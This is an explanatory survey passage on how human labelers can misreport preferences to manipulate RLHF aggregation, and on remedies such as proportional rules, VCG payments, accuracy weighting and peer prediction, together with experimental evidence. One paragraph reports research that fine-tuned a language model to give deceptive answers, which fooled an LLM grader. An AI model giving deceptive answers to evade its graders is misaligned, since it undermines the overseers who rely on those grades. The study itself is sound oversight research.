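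Pooled RLHF fails for every choice of γ₁ and γ₂, since even a 2% minority could win outright in the earlier Borda example. An example with a larger group needs only three outputs. Suppose 30% of people rank the outputs x, y, z, 45% rank them y, x, z, and 25% rank them z, x, y. The average Borda scores are 1.30 for x, 1.20 for y and 0.50 for z, so the system always produces x. If the 45% who favor y all rank x last, x falls to 0.85 and z rises to 0.95, while y stays at 1.20, so the system always produces y.

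#### How a third of the population can win under Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the reward model with a game between two policies, each trained to produce outputs that people prefer to the other's. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This method prevents some failures of a single reward score, but groups can still manipulate it.

Suppose x, y and z are each the favorite of about a third of the people, with x's group one percentage point above a third and y's one point below. Within each group, people are evenly split over the two outputs that aren't their favorite. Output x narrowly beats both others, so the trained policy always produces it. Now z's supporters all claim to prefer y to x. The comparisons form a cycle:

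- y beats x with about 66% of the vote.
- x beats z with 50.5%.
- z beats y with 50.5%.

A policy that relies on x risks losing heavily to y, and z beats y. The equilibrium produces z 94% of the time, although z's supporters are a third of the population and got nothing when they were honest. As the first group's lead shrinks toward zero, z's probability approaches 100%.

#### What pooled comparisons can't reveal

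Random dictatorship would solve the problem, but a developer who didn't record who made each comparison can't carry it out when there are three or more outputs. Kim and colleagues prove this with two populations:

- In one, a third of the people rank the outputs x, y, z, a third rank them y, x, z, and a third rank them z, x, y.
- In the other, two thirds rank them x, y, z and one third rank them z, y, x.

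In both populations, x beats y, x beats z and y beats z, each with two thirds of the vote, so the pooled data are identical. Yet a random dictatorship should produce the three outputs equally often in the first population and never produce y in the second. Pooled RLHF could match a random dictatorship when the system only chose between two outputs because, with two outputs, an output's share of the votes is also the share of people who like it best.

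Kim and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit on the share of people who have each output as their favorite. Everyone whose favorite is x picks x in every comparison, so their share can't exceed u, the share of votes x receives in its worst matchup. The paper's rule produces each output with probability proportional to its u. In both populations above, u is ⅔ for x and ⅓ each for y and z, so the rule produces x half the time and y and z a quarter of the time each.

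In the earlier example, where 45% of people favored y, the rule gives the lie much less effect:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled RLHF, honest answers | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Pooled RLHF, y's supporters rank x last | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Kim and colleagues' rule, honest answers | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| Kim and colleagues' rule, y's supporters rank x last | 30% | 45% | 25% |

The lie raises y's probability only to its supporters' true share. It also lowers the probability of x, their second choice, so they gain only if they value x less than about 64% as much as y. Kim and colleagues leave out the loss to x because they assume that a group cares only about its favorite.

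In general, a group with share w can't raise its favorite's probability above (1 + w)/2. This limit is weak for small groups, because it allows a group of 2% to raise its favorite's probability to 51%. But a small group's favorite can get that high only if most other people also rank it highly. Kim and colleagues state that the axiom doesn't remove any individual's incentive to misreport, and it doesn't cover coalitions of people with different favorites.

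#### The price of proportionality

The same rule gives every group some representation. Kim and colleagues call this population-proportional alignment. To measure it, they divide each output's probability by its supporters' share of the population and take the lowest result. Pooled RLHF and Nash learning can score 0 because they may ignore whole groups. No method that uses only pooled comparisons can guarantee a score above 2/M, where M is the number of outputs. If there are 20 outputs and every pooled comparison is a tie, the developer can do no better than produce each output 5% of the time. But the tie could come from a population in which half the people rank one output first and the other half rank it last, and that output's supporters would then get a tenth of their share.

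Proportionality can greatly reduce welfare when most people agree, because the rule keeps producing outputs that only a minority wants. It can also achieve more welfare than a random dictatorship. In the earlier example with ten different favorites and a shared second choice, a random dictatorship achieved about 10% of the best welfare. Kim and colleagues' rule produces the shared choice 47% of the time and achieves about 53%, because an output that does well in every matchup gets a high u even if it is nobody's favorite.

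A developer can move the policy toward majority rule by multiplying each u by exp(cu). A larger c concentrates the policy on the output with the highest u. Kim and colleagues tested this on rankings of 20 movies by 1,297 people, drawing 100,000 comparisons in each of 50 runs. They measured quality by how often people would prefer the recommended movie to a random one.

| | Preferred to a random movie | Proportionality | Average gain from a group's lie |
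|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled RLHF | 77.8% | 0 | 0.061 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 | 0.012 |
| Kim and colleagues, c = 0 | 59.9% | 0.49 | Not given |
| Kim and colleagues, c = 1 | Not given | Not given | 0.0009 |

The gain is the average increase in the favorite's probability when one group misreports. At c = 1, it is about 70 times smaller than under pooled RLHF. But the fully proportional rule loses nearly two thirds of pooled RLHF's improvement over a random recommendation, which would score 50% in the first column. As c grows, the rule reaches the same 77.8% as pooled RLHF, but proportionality falls to 0.

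They also fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. On questions about favorite colors, with ten colors and 1,000 simulated people, those people preferred the fully proportional model's answers to the original model's 61.6% of the time, compared with 85.7% for direct preference optimization. On a larger set of ordinary instructions, with GPT-4.1 standing in for groups of people who wanted different styles or levels of expertise, the two methods differed by less than a percentage point. Kim and colleagues measured quality and proportionality in these experiments but not manipulation, so their evidence that the rule resists lying comes from the movie rankings.

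### When a share of the data is corrupt

Corruption-robust RLHF, the approach to saboteurs described at the start, limits the harm from a fixed share of bad data without trying to influence what people report. It also covers coordinated groups, even if the developer doesn't know what they want.

The loss depends on the share of comparisons that are corrupted, and more data doesn't remove it. Suppose 55% of honest comparisons favor y over x, and an adversary controls 10% of all comparisons and always picks x. Then y wins only 49.5% of all comparisons. An honest population in which a narrow majority prefers x would produce the same data, so no method can choose correctly in both cases. An adversary with 10% of the data can overturn any honest majority smaller than about 56%.

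Robust rules limit the damage that false reports can do. If 100 out of 1,000 labelers report false weights, they can move a mean as far as the cap on reports allows, but they can move a median only to about the 44th or 56th percentile of the honest reports. The geometric median has a similar property in several dimensions, and engineers already use it to combine updates from untrusted computers.

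El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that such methods usually assume most participants are honest, but any user of a recommendation or moderation system may want to bias it. If lying benefits one labeler, it also benefits others with similar preferences, so a developer has no reason to expect the dishonest share to stay at 10%.

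## Can payments or checks against the facts remove the conflict?

Under the rules so far, a labeler who lies risks only a worse policy. A developer who can also take away money or influence has more ways to encourage honesty. With payments, a rule can be exactly strategyproof and still choose the policy with the highest social welfare, so the 1/k ceiling no longer applies.

### Paying for the harm to others

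The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, mentioned earlier, builds on papers that William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves published in 1961, 1971 and 1973. Each person states what every output is worth to them in money, the developer chooses the output with the highest total, and each person pays for what their report costs everyone else. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, write labeler i's payment as

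max over x of Σ b_j(x) − Σ b_j(x*).

Both sums run over everyone except labeler i. b_j(x) is the value that labeler j reports for output x, and x* is the chosen output. The first term is the highest total reported value the others could have had without labeler i, and the second is the total they get from x*.

In the running example, output a is worth ½ to Ann and ½ to Ben, while output b is worth ¾ to Ann and nothing to Ben. Suppose these values are amounts of money. In the second row below, Ann repeats her earlier lie, reporting 0 for a and ¾ for b.

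| | Output | Ann's reward | Ann pays | Ann keeps | Ben's reward | Ben pays | Ben keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | a | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |
| Ann lies | b | ¾ | ½ | ¼ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ann still gets the output she prefers by lying, but she has to pay the ½ that Ben loses. She ends up with ¼ instead of ½.

The same reasoning works for any number of people and outputs. Ann ends up with her true reward plus everyone else's reported rewards, minus an amount her report can't change, so she wants the output with the highest sum of those rewards. If she reports honestly, the developer chooses that output, whatever the others report.

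Ben pays ¼ although he is honest, because without him the developer would choose b and Ann would be ¼ better off. He still gains by taking part, because if he stayed silent he would get b, which is worth nothing to him.

The developer can't pass Ben's ¼ on to Ann, because she could then gain by exaggerating. Ben's payment equals the gap Ann reports between b and a. If she claimed a gap of 0.49, the developer would still choose a, and she would receive 0.49 instead of ¼. The money generally has to go to someone outside the group.

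### Fine-tuning one model for several groups

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a company that fine-tunes one language model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialties. Each group reports a reward model and how many members it has. The company maximizes the members' total reward minus a penalty for how far the fine-tuned model drifts from the original.

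Rewards can't be negative, and each group's rewards must either add up to 1 or have a maximum of 1. Sun and colleagues prove that these limits don't prevent lying when there are no payments. If a group likes some outputs more than others but gives even its least favorite a positive reward, it always gains by understating that reward, whatever the other groups report (Theorem 4.2), because the trained model then produces that output less often. If the group's lowest reward is 0, it has to change other rewards instead. Theorem 4.3 gives a condition under which some such lie benefits the group, and Sun and colleagues argue that this condition is very likely to hold.

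To find a group's payment, the company calculates the other groups' total reward minus the drift penalty, once for a model trained without the group and once for the final model. The group pays the difference. Each group then does best by reporting both its reward model and its size honestly, and an honest group never pays more than the model is worth to it (Proposition 4.4).

We can apply this rule to Ann and Ben, with the same drift penalty as in the earlier example (β = ⅛).

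| | Chance of b | Ann's reward | Ann pays | Ann keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is honest | 27% | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| Ann claims a gap of ¾ | 73% | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

Ann now pays a little even when she is honest, because with a drift penalty every report shifts the probabilities slightly.

For the usual drift penalty, any other payment rule that makes honesty optimal differs from this one only by an amount that the group's own report can't affect (Corollary 4.10). If the company never pays the groups, it must charge each of them at least as much as this rule does (Theorem 4.11). The rule requires an objective that adds up the groups' rewards, so it doesn't work for MaxMin-RLHF.

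The calculation takes a lot of computing because the company has to train an extra model for each group, leaving that group out. If each of a thousand labelers counts as a group, that means a thousand extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The company can compare the final model with versions saved during its training, which requires no extra training but weakens the guarantee of honesty. Or it can stop the extra training runs early, which preserves the guarantee but can produce negative payments, meaning the company owes a group money.

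#### When the reward models are inaccurate

A company that learns reward models from data will get them slightly wrong. If no output's reward is off by more than ε, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting (Theorem 4.12). With rewards up to 1 and errors up to 0.01, that is at most 0.02 per member.

The proof compares an honest report with a lie. The errors can make the model that results from honesty look better to the company than it is by at most wε, and the model that results from lying look worse by at most wε. The theorem requires a limit on the error for every possible output, but comparisons usually limit only the average error on outputs like those the labelers saw, so ε could be large for a language model that can write almost anything.

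#### The experiments

Sun and colleagues tested the payments with Llama-2 7B, a language model from Meta. In one task, one simulated group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humor. In the second task, one group wanted faithful summaries and the other wanted high-quality ones. To save computation, the researchers blended models trained for each goal and chose the best blend from a fixed list. A group could lie by overstating its size or by reporting a reward model that lowered the scores of whatever the other group liked. Both lies got the group a model it valued more but also raised its payment, and in every case the group was best off after payment if it reported honestly.

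They also simulated a group of 4 members who wanted helpfulness, a group of 5 who wanted harmlessness and a group of 3 who wanted humor. The table shows what happened when the helpfulness group overstated its size.

| Size the first group claims | Value of the model to the group | Payment | Group keeps | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (true) | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 8 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
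| 12 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

Honest groups can face heavy charges. In a similar simulation with groups of 3, 2 and 1 members, the largest group reported honestly and still paid 2.09 for a model worth 2.66 to it, or 79% of that value.

Groups lose very little by telling small lies. In simulations with five groups and ten outputs, a group raised its reported reward for its favorite output and lowered the one for its least favorite by the same amount. The group lost about 0.0008 on average when it changed each reward by 0.01, and about 0.00001 when it changed each by 0.001. The payments therefore discourage large distortions but give people little reason to be precise.

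#### Opinions and advertising

Park and colleagues ask labelers for probabilities instead of choices. They show how one person can control a rule that takes the lowest probability anyone gives to each answer and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose one labeler honestly gives two answers 60% and 40%, and everyone else honestly gives them 20% and 80%. If all report honestly, the result is 33/67. If the one labeler instead reports about 87/13, the result is exactly 60/40, that labeler's honest opinion, however many people disagree.

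Park and colleagues propose choosing the result with the smallest total distance from everyone's opinions, and charging each labeler for how much their feedback increases the total distance for everyone else. Honesty is then optimal (Theorem 5.1), and the developer doesn't have to assume anything about how rewards produce opinions. But the proof assumes that a unit of distance is worth the same amount of money to everyone. Their experiments test how well reward models predict choices, not whether the payments work.

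*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* also describes a mechanism by Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) that uses auction-style payments to get honest valuations in online advertising. Payments suit this setting because advertisers already measure their stakes in money and expect to pay for influence.

### Can a developer charge labelers?

Most labelers, unlike advertisers, are workers who expect a wage or users who give feedback for free. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could charge them through taxes, or that a large AI company could make negative payments. A simpler solution is to pay everyone a flat fee and subtract the charge. A fee that doesn't depend on a labeler's own report doesn't change their incentives, and a fee of ¼ would fully compensate Ben. To ensure that no labeler ends up owing money, the fee has to cover the largest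 possible charge.

Differences in wealth are a harder problem. Suppose a point of reward is worth $4 to Ann, who is rich, and $1 to Ben. Output a is then worth $2 to Ann and $0.50 to Ben, while b is worth $3 to Ann and nothing to Ben. If both are honest, b wins by $3 to $2.50, and Ann willingly pays $0.50. Average reward still falls from ½ to ⅜, as it did when Ann lied without payments. The rule maximizes the total amount people are willing to pay, which matches social welfare only if money is worth the same to everyone.

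A developer could correct for this by dividing Ann's bids by four, but would have to know how much a dollar is worth to her, and she would have a reason to hide her wealth. Giving everyone the same number of credits wouldn't solve the problem either. If people can't use the credits for anything else, they lose nothing by spending them, so on a single decision everyone would claim as strong a preference as their credits allow.

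Comparisons don't supply the necessary numbers in any case, because the consistency of people's choices has no fixed exchange rate with dollars.

People who cooperate can also avoid the charges. Suppose Ann and her sister each prefer b by ¼, and the other labelers together prefer a by 1. If each sister claims to prefer b by 2, b wins. It would still win if only one sister had reported, so neither changes the result alone and neither pays anything.

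### Weighting people by their accuracy

Hao and Duan (2024) object in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* that payments involve complicated billing. In their method, labelers who turn out to be wrong lose influence instead of money. In the extended version from May 2026, workers answer questions such as whether a road is congested, and the platform later learns the truth from sensors in the road.

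Each worker starts with a weight of 1 and reports a probability for each question. The platform uses the weighted average of the reports to fine-tune its model. Once it knows the answers, it updates every worker's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error).

The error is the difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the road was congested and 0 if it wasn't. The step size α determines how quickly the weights of inaccurate workers fall.

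Suppose a worker believes there is a 60% chance of congestion and reports x. The expected squared error is

0.6(1 − x)² + 0.4x² = (x − 0.6)² + 0.24.

The expected squared error is lowest when x is 0.6, so an honest report preserves the most weight on average. Reporting 1 raises the expected error from 0.24 to 0.40. Honesty is the best choice here only because the error is squared. With the plain distance between report and outcome, the expected error would be 0.48 for an honest report and 0.40 for a report of 1. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) showed this contrast for standard weighting rules.

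#### Regret

Hao and Duan measure the platform's performance by its regret, which is its total squared error minus that of the worker who turns out to be most accurate. With N workers and T rounds, the regret is at most 3√(T·ln(N)/2). For 50 workers, the average regret per round is at most 0.42 after 100 rounds and 0.042 after 10,000.

The median's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Suppose one of three workers is always right and the other two always report 50%. The median is then always 50%, with a squared error of 0.25 per round, while the best worker has no error. After 1,000 rounds, the median's regret is 250, while the weighting rule's is at most 70.

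Hao and Duan's 2024 analysis also shows that the median isn't always strategyproof. Under the median, honesty is optimal for workers who want the result to be close to their own view. But if workers want the platform to choose the report they submitted, they do best by guessing what the others will say, and all the reports can converge on an arbitrary number.

The check doesn't have to be perfect. If it is wrong with probability ε, a worker's best report is at most ε away from their true belief, and the average regret rises by at most 2ε (Proposition 3). For example, with a 5% error rate, the best report for a worker who is certain of congestion is 95%.

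In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate worker's share of the weight rose from 20% to over 90% within 500 rounds. When the platform could ask only one worker per round, the share reached nearly 80% after 2,500 rounds. Hao and Duan also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to judge whether radio channels were in use. Their method corrected more of the original model's mistakes than the median or several other weighting methods did. The reports came from radio receivers, so the experiment tested how well the method combines reports, not whether people answer honestly.

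#### Do people care about weight or their share of it?

The proof of honesty assumes that workers want the largest possible weight, which is true if the platform pays them in proportion to it. But a worker's influence depends on their share of the total weight, and *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows that workers who care about their share can gain by lying under the same update rule.

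Suppose nine workers report no chance of congestion and a tenth believes the chance is 50%. If the road is congested, the other nine lose weight, so whatever weight the tenth worker still has becomes a larger share of the total. Accuracy helps the tenth worker more in that case, so they gain by reporting more than 50%. The best report is about 62% if α is ½ and 52% if α is 0.08. Since α gets smaller as the number of rounds grows, the problem becomes less serious. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) recounts a similar result for Hedge, a closely related rule: workers should never stray from their true beliefs by more than an amount proportional to 1/√T.

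Freeman and colleagues' solution is to compare each worker's error with the average error, weighted by everyone's shares:

new share = old share × (1 − η × (own error − average error)),

where η is the step size. The shares always add up to 1, and a worker's new share falls in a straight line as their own squared error rises, so honesty maximizes the expected share. With K workers, the regret is at most 2√(T·ln(K)), which is about as good as without any guarantee of honesty.

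This holds only for workers who think one round ahead. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gives the first rule that keeps regret low and makes honesty optimal no matter which future rounds workers care about. For each past question, the platform draws one worker at random and gives them a penalty point with probability ½ plus a quarter of their error. It then follows the worker with the fewest points. Workers can lower their expected number of points only by being accurate. The regret grows roughly in proportion to √(TN), where N is the number of workers, so for 50 workers it is between three and four times as high as under Freeman and colleagues' rule if we ignore constants and logarithms. The proof also assumes that each worker treats the questions as unrelated, which is doubtful for traffic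 on neighboring roads.

### Why this works for facts but not for values

Road sensors show whether a road was congested, regardless of what the workers wanted, but no sensor can show whether Ann is right to prefer directness to caution.

Hao and Duan's 2024 version applies the method to preferences by treating customers' later choices as the truth. Suppose Ann prefers output b but expects 60% of customers to prefer output a. To keep her weight, she should report 60%. The method gives her a reason to forecast other people's preferences honestly, but it does not collect her own. That can be useful if labelers know the customers well. But the customers' preferences then determine the policy, so customers who understand this have the same motive to misreport that the labelers had.

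The method also assumes that labelers want influence for its own sake. If Ann cares about the policy, she can build up weight by forecasting honestly and then misreport on the questions that matter most to her. With 50 workers, 500 rounds and 20 questions per round, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at 0.083. If Ann reports 0% instead of 60% on one question, her expected squared error on it rises by 0.36, and she loses only about 0.15% of her weight. In the last round, she can misreport without losing any future influence.

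If nearly all the weight ends up with one worker, that is a success on factual questions, because that worker is usually right, but a dictatorship on questions of value. Many comparisons involve both facts and values, since one medical answer can be more accurate and another more considerate. A developer could ask about accuracy separately and check those answers, but would still need another rule for everything else.

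### Can other people's reports replace the facts?

When the correct answer is unknown, a developer might weight people by how often they agree with the majority. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation* proves that people can then gain by reporting what they expect the majority to say. Peer prediction also uses other people's reports, but it rewards each report by how much it improves the prediction of what someone else reported.

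Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a language model to make the predictions. A report's score is

log P(other person's report, given this report) − log P(other person's report).

Suppose two people judge whether a medical answer is safe. Everyone expects them to agree on "safe" 40% of the time, agree on "unsafe" 40% of the time, and disagree the other 20%. A person who thinks the answer is safe therefore expects the other to say "safe" with probability 80%, compared with 50% in general.

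| Report | Score if the other says "safe" | Score if the other says "unsafe" | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" (honest) | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0.19 |
| "Unsafe" (a lie) | −0.92 | 0.47 | −0.64 |

An answer that reveals nothing scores zero, so vagueness doesn't pay either.

This guarantee is weaker than strategyproofness, because honesty is best only if the other people are honest too (Theorem 1). If both people in the example always reported the opposite of what they thought, they would score as well as if both were honest. The theorem does show that no stable pattern of behavior scores higher than honesty.

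The theorem also requires everyone to agree in advance on how likely each combination of views is. People who disagree about values often disagree about this too, since each side may think most people share its view. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is still nearly optimal if there are enough participants and predictors and their expectations are representative of one population (Theorem 2). If the two constants that measure how much expectations vary are both 1, the bound for limiting the gain from lying to 0.1 with 95% confidence is about 1,300 participants for a yes-or-no question and about 1.6 million for free-text answers of up to about 1,000 characters.

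Qiu and colleagues ran experiments with language models as participants, using questions from 85 subject areas. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers. Training it on peer prediction scores then recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even though the model that calculated the scores had only 135 million parameters. A language model asked to grade the answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. The questions had correct answers, which the researchers could use to measure truthfulness, so the results don't show whether peer prediction gets people to report their values honestly.

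In principle, the method can cover opinions, and in 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a version for subjective questions. It could also complement differential privacy, which in a large population gives labelers little reason either to lie or to be honest. A small payment based on peer prediction would give them a reason to be honest. In the medical example, lying lowers the expected score by 0.83, so a payment of a few cents per point could outweigh a very small gain from a better policy.

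But peer prediction can detect a lie only if a person's true preference is related to other people's. In the proof of the 1/k ceiling, Eva wanted an output that nobody else wanted, and the rule needed information about whether it was worth 0.001 or 1 to her. Other labelers' reports don't contain that information, so both claims would earn her the same score.

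## Do people misreport when it would pay them to?

A strategyproof rule usually lowers welfare somewhat, and it benefits a developer only if people would otherwise lie. Economists have studied whether people lie by having them vote under rules that do and don't reward exaggeration. In the laboratory, most people soon stop voting honestly when the rule rewards exaggeration. The few studies of real decisions have found much less exaggeration.

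### Mean voting in the laboratory

*Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) reports an experiment in which 120 people, mainly students, voted in groups of five on how to divide 100 units of money among three public projects. The researchers assigned each person an ideal division and paid them more the closer the group's result came to it. An exact match paid €2 in a round, and a result with just 2 units in the wrong project paid €1.05. Participants earned about €14 on average for 75 minutes, including €5 for turning up.

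Half of the groups used the mean of the five proposals, and only 6% of their votes matched the voter's assigned ideal. In the rounds where people didn't know each other's ideals, the share of honest votes fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth. About 36% of all votes under the mean exactly matched what theory predicts for strategic voters, which usually meant giving the whole budget to one project, and another 13% came close. Fewer votes matched the prediction when the best lie was harder to find. The share was only 11% in the one set of ideals where some voters' best strategy was to back a project other than their favorite.

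Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, had earlier tested the mean on a simpler decision, the quantity of a single public good. They found less misreporting, and the results fell between those that honest voting and fully strategic voting would have produced.

Discarding outliers leaves most of the incentive to misreport in place. In *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) compare the mean, the median, and a rule that drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. They prove that unless the rule drops everything but the median, everyone except possibly one person still does best by reporting an extreme.

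Suppose five people with ideals of 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 choose a number from 0 to 10. If the group takes the mean of their reports, the two with low ideals report 0 and the other three report 10, so the result is 6. If the group drops one 0 and one 10 before averaging, the same reports give 6.67. The median ideal is 8. Dropping outliers therefore moves the result toward the median voter's ideal and away from the middle of the scale, but people still exaggerate.

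Louis and colleagues' laboratory groups of five behaved much as predicted. Participants misreported to broadly the same extent whether or not extreme reports were dropped, and became more honest only under the median. The published version, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), adds that dropping outliers promotes efficiency, so it can be worth doing even though it doesn't make people honest.

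### Lying when honesty would do as well

Puppe and Rollmann's other groups took the median for each project and rescaled the three medians to add up to 100. The rescaling makes the rule slightly manipulable. In one set of ideals, honest voting gave medians of 10, 10 and 60, which the rule scaled up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. The first voter wanted 20, 20 and 60, and could have got that by reporting 35, 35 and 30. The medians would then have been 10, 10 and 30, and rescaling would have doubled them. In the two sets of ideals that allowed such a lie, no voter who could have used it found it.

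Yet only 19% of the votes under this rule were honest, and the share fell in later rounds. Most voters could not improve the result whatever they reported, so lying did not hurt them. About 60% of votes were as good for the voter as any other, assuming everyone else was honest. When people knew each other's ideals, those whose vote could decide the result were honest 42% of the time, compared with 19% for the rest. Some participants said they had misreported to irritate the others. Puppe and Rollmann note that in an earlier experiment with only two projects, where the median is exactly strategyproof, voters also lied when honesty would have served them equally well.

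The median still produced better results. The average payoff per round was 39 cents under the median and 33 under the mean, although both rules would have led to the same divisions if everyone had played the equilibrium the researchers expected. Many of the lies didn't move the median. That is good enough for a developer who needs only the median, but one who also uses the answers to estimate social welfare, or to find out whom a policy would harm, would get false results.

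#### Seeing that honesty is best

To see why honesty is optimal under the median, a voter has to compare an honest report with a false one for each set of reports other people might make. With the other reports held fixed, lying never helps. A voter who lets them vary might conclude that lying works better. Suppose the voter's ideal is 7. If everyone else reports 2, an honest report leads to 2, but if everyone else reports 7, a false report of 10 leads to 7.

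Economists call a rule obviously strategyproof if even the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of a lie, so nobody has to reason about what others might report. A median vote doesn't meet this standard, but a random dictatorship does if the developer draws the person first and asks for their preferences afterward, because that person simply chooses the outcome.

The Pessimistic Median of MLEs is much harder to understand than an ordinary median, because it adds confidence regions and a worst-case calculation. Its guarantee also depends on assumptions that labelers can't check, so they would have to trust the developer that the guarantee holds.

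The complexity also makes it hard for people to see which lies would help them, as it did in Puppe and Rollmann's experiment. But Iris gained by simply exaggerating, which people may try even when they don't understand the rule. The theory limits how much she can gain this way, but doesn't predict how many people will exaggerate.

### Donations and ski judges

Puppe and Rollmann (2022), in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, repeated the comparison with real money and people's own preferences. They invited 510 students, in groups of 17, to vote on how to divide a €100 donation per group between a bicycle workshop and a campus garden, and 140 voted. Half of the groups used the mean vote and half used the median.

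If people had voted strategically, votes under the mean should have been more extreme than votes under the median. The researchers found no significant difference between the two in the votes or their spread. When asked afterward, 5 of 74 voters under the mean and 6 of 66 under the median said they had not voted for their true ideal. One of the five wanted €85 for the workshop, expected the group to give it €51, and voted for €100.

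Feeling powerless doesn't explain why the others voted honestly. Under the mean rule, an average vote changed the result by about €4.50, and 81% of voters overestimated their influence. Inexperience doesn't fully explain the difference from the laboratory either, since nearly four fifths of votes there were already dishonest in the first round. A more plausible reason is that laboratory participants had no attachment to their assigned ideals and earned money from the result, so they treated the vote as a game. This experiment can't confirm that explanation. It also relied on people to admit their own lies, and 140 votes may be too few to reveal moderate exaggeration.

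Professional judges offer evidence from decisions with higher stakes. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, analyzed 29,383 scores from freeski halfpipe competitions, where judges rate each run from 0 to 100. Until 2018, each run's final score was the average of five judges' scores. Organizers then moved to panels of six or, occasionally, seven judges and began dropping the highest and lowest scores.

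| | All scores dropped or kept | Extra points for an athlete from the judge's own country |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | All kept | 0.365 |
| After the change | Highest and lowest dropped | 0.125, not statistically significant |

Before the change, a judge rating a compatriot gave the panel's highest score 28% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would do so 20% of the time. But the bias was small. If one judge in five adds 0.365 points, the average rises by only 0.07, and a judge determined to help a compatriot could have added far more.

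Dropping the highest and lowest scores doesn't remove the incentive to inflate a score. Suppose five of six judges give 86, 87, 88, 88 and 89. If the sixth honestly gives 87, the middle four scores average 87.5. If the sixth gives 95 instead, the rule drops the 95 but keeps the 89, and the average rises to 88. Krumer and colleagues suggest that reputation may restrain judges, because the official results show the dropped scores crossed out beside each judge's other scores. Labelers usually don't face this kind of public scrutiny.

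The effect of the change is also uncertain. The bias was no longer statistically significant afterward, but in the full data the fall in bias wasn't significant. In men's finals the bias fell from 0.64 to 0.11 points, while in women's finals it barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.47. From the 2019/20 season, an automatic alert also warned head judges when scores were far apart, which may explain part of the fall. Some of the original bias may also have been sincere, if judges prefer the style of skiing they know from home.

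### Do AI labelers act strategically?

Research on strategic feedback for AI has mostly assumed that labelers misreport, and none of the papers cited here documents a labeler skewing comparisons to change a model. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* refers to recent findings that workers may misreport to gain influence or pay. But its sources for this include papers by Sun and colleagues and by Park and colleagues, which propose payments to prevent lying and don't measure how often people lie. Sun and colleagues simulated the groups in their experiments, Qiu and colleagues used language models as participants, and Wojtowicz and colleagues treated real people's choices as honest.

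The same crowdsourcing paper does give two examples of real misreporting. Weather forecasters may overstate the chance of rain to gain influence over a combined forecast. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, many workers have falsely claimed to have the experience, background or device that a better-paid task required. Lying to qualify for a task is weak evidence about whether workers would misstate which of two chatbot answers they prefer.

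Paid annotators have the weakest reason to steer a model. Many will never use it, and they may not know how the developer combines their answers. But they have reasons to finish quickly, to keep their jobs, and to guess the majority's answer if the developer rewards agreement. Such guessing makes people's opinions look more unanimous than they are. A strategyproof rule doesn't prevent it, because the rule only removes the incentive to misreport in order to change the policy.

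Volunteers and other people with a stake in a decision are closer to the theoretical model. The food donation data that Wojtowicz and colleagues used came from 19 people involved with the program. In a group that small, each person has noticeable influence, and members may know what the others want and be able to agree on a strategy. These conditions resemble those in a laboratory experiment, except that the participants really care about the outcome.

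Ordinary users are also affected by the resulting model, but each is one of a great many and rarely learns whether a rating had any effect. Researchers have shown that user ratings can steer a model that other people share, so a determined group could try to do this deliberately. An organized community could also tell its members how to rate, so they would not need to work out a strategy themselves.

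Most labelers also lack the information that helped laboratory participants learn to exaggerate. Puppe and Rollmann's participants saw the group's result after every round. In laboratory votes by Borda count, the rule that pooled RLHF approximates, participants manipulate more when they know how the others voted. Labelers normally don't see each other's answers, and they don't see the trained model until much later. Publishing the data and aggregation rules would make developers more accountable, but it would also give strategic labelers some of this information.

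### When there is no settled preference

Labelers often give different answers to the same question, whether or not they are strategic. Ghafouri and colleagues found evidence of unstable preferences in two datasets where people score content from 0 or 1 to 100. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical items rated by the same person. The two scores were at least 15 points apart in 136 of those pairs, or 20%. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

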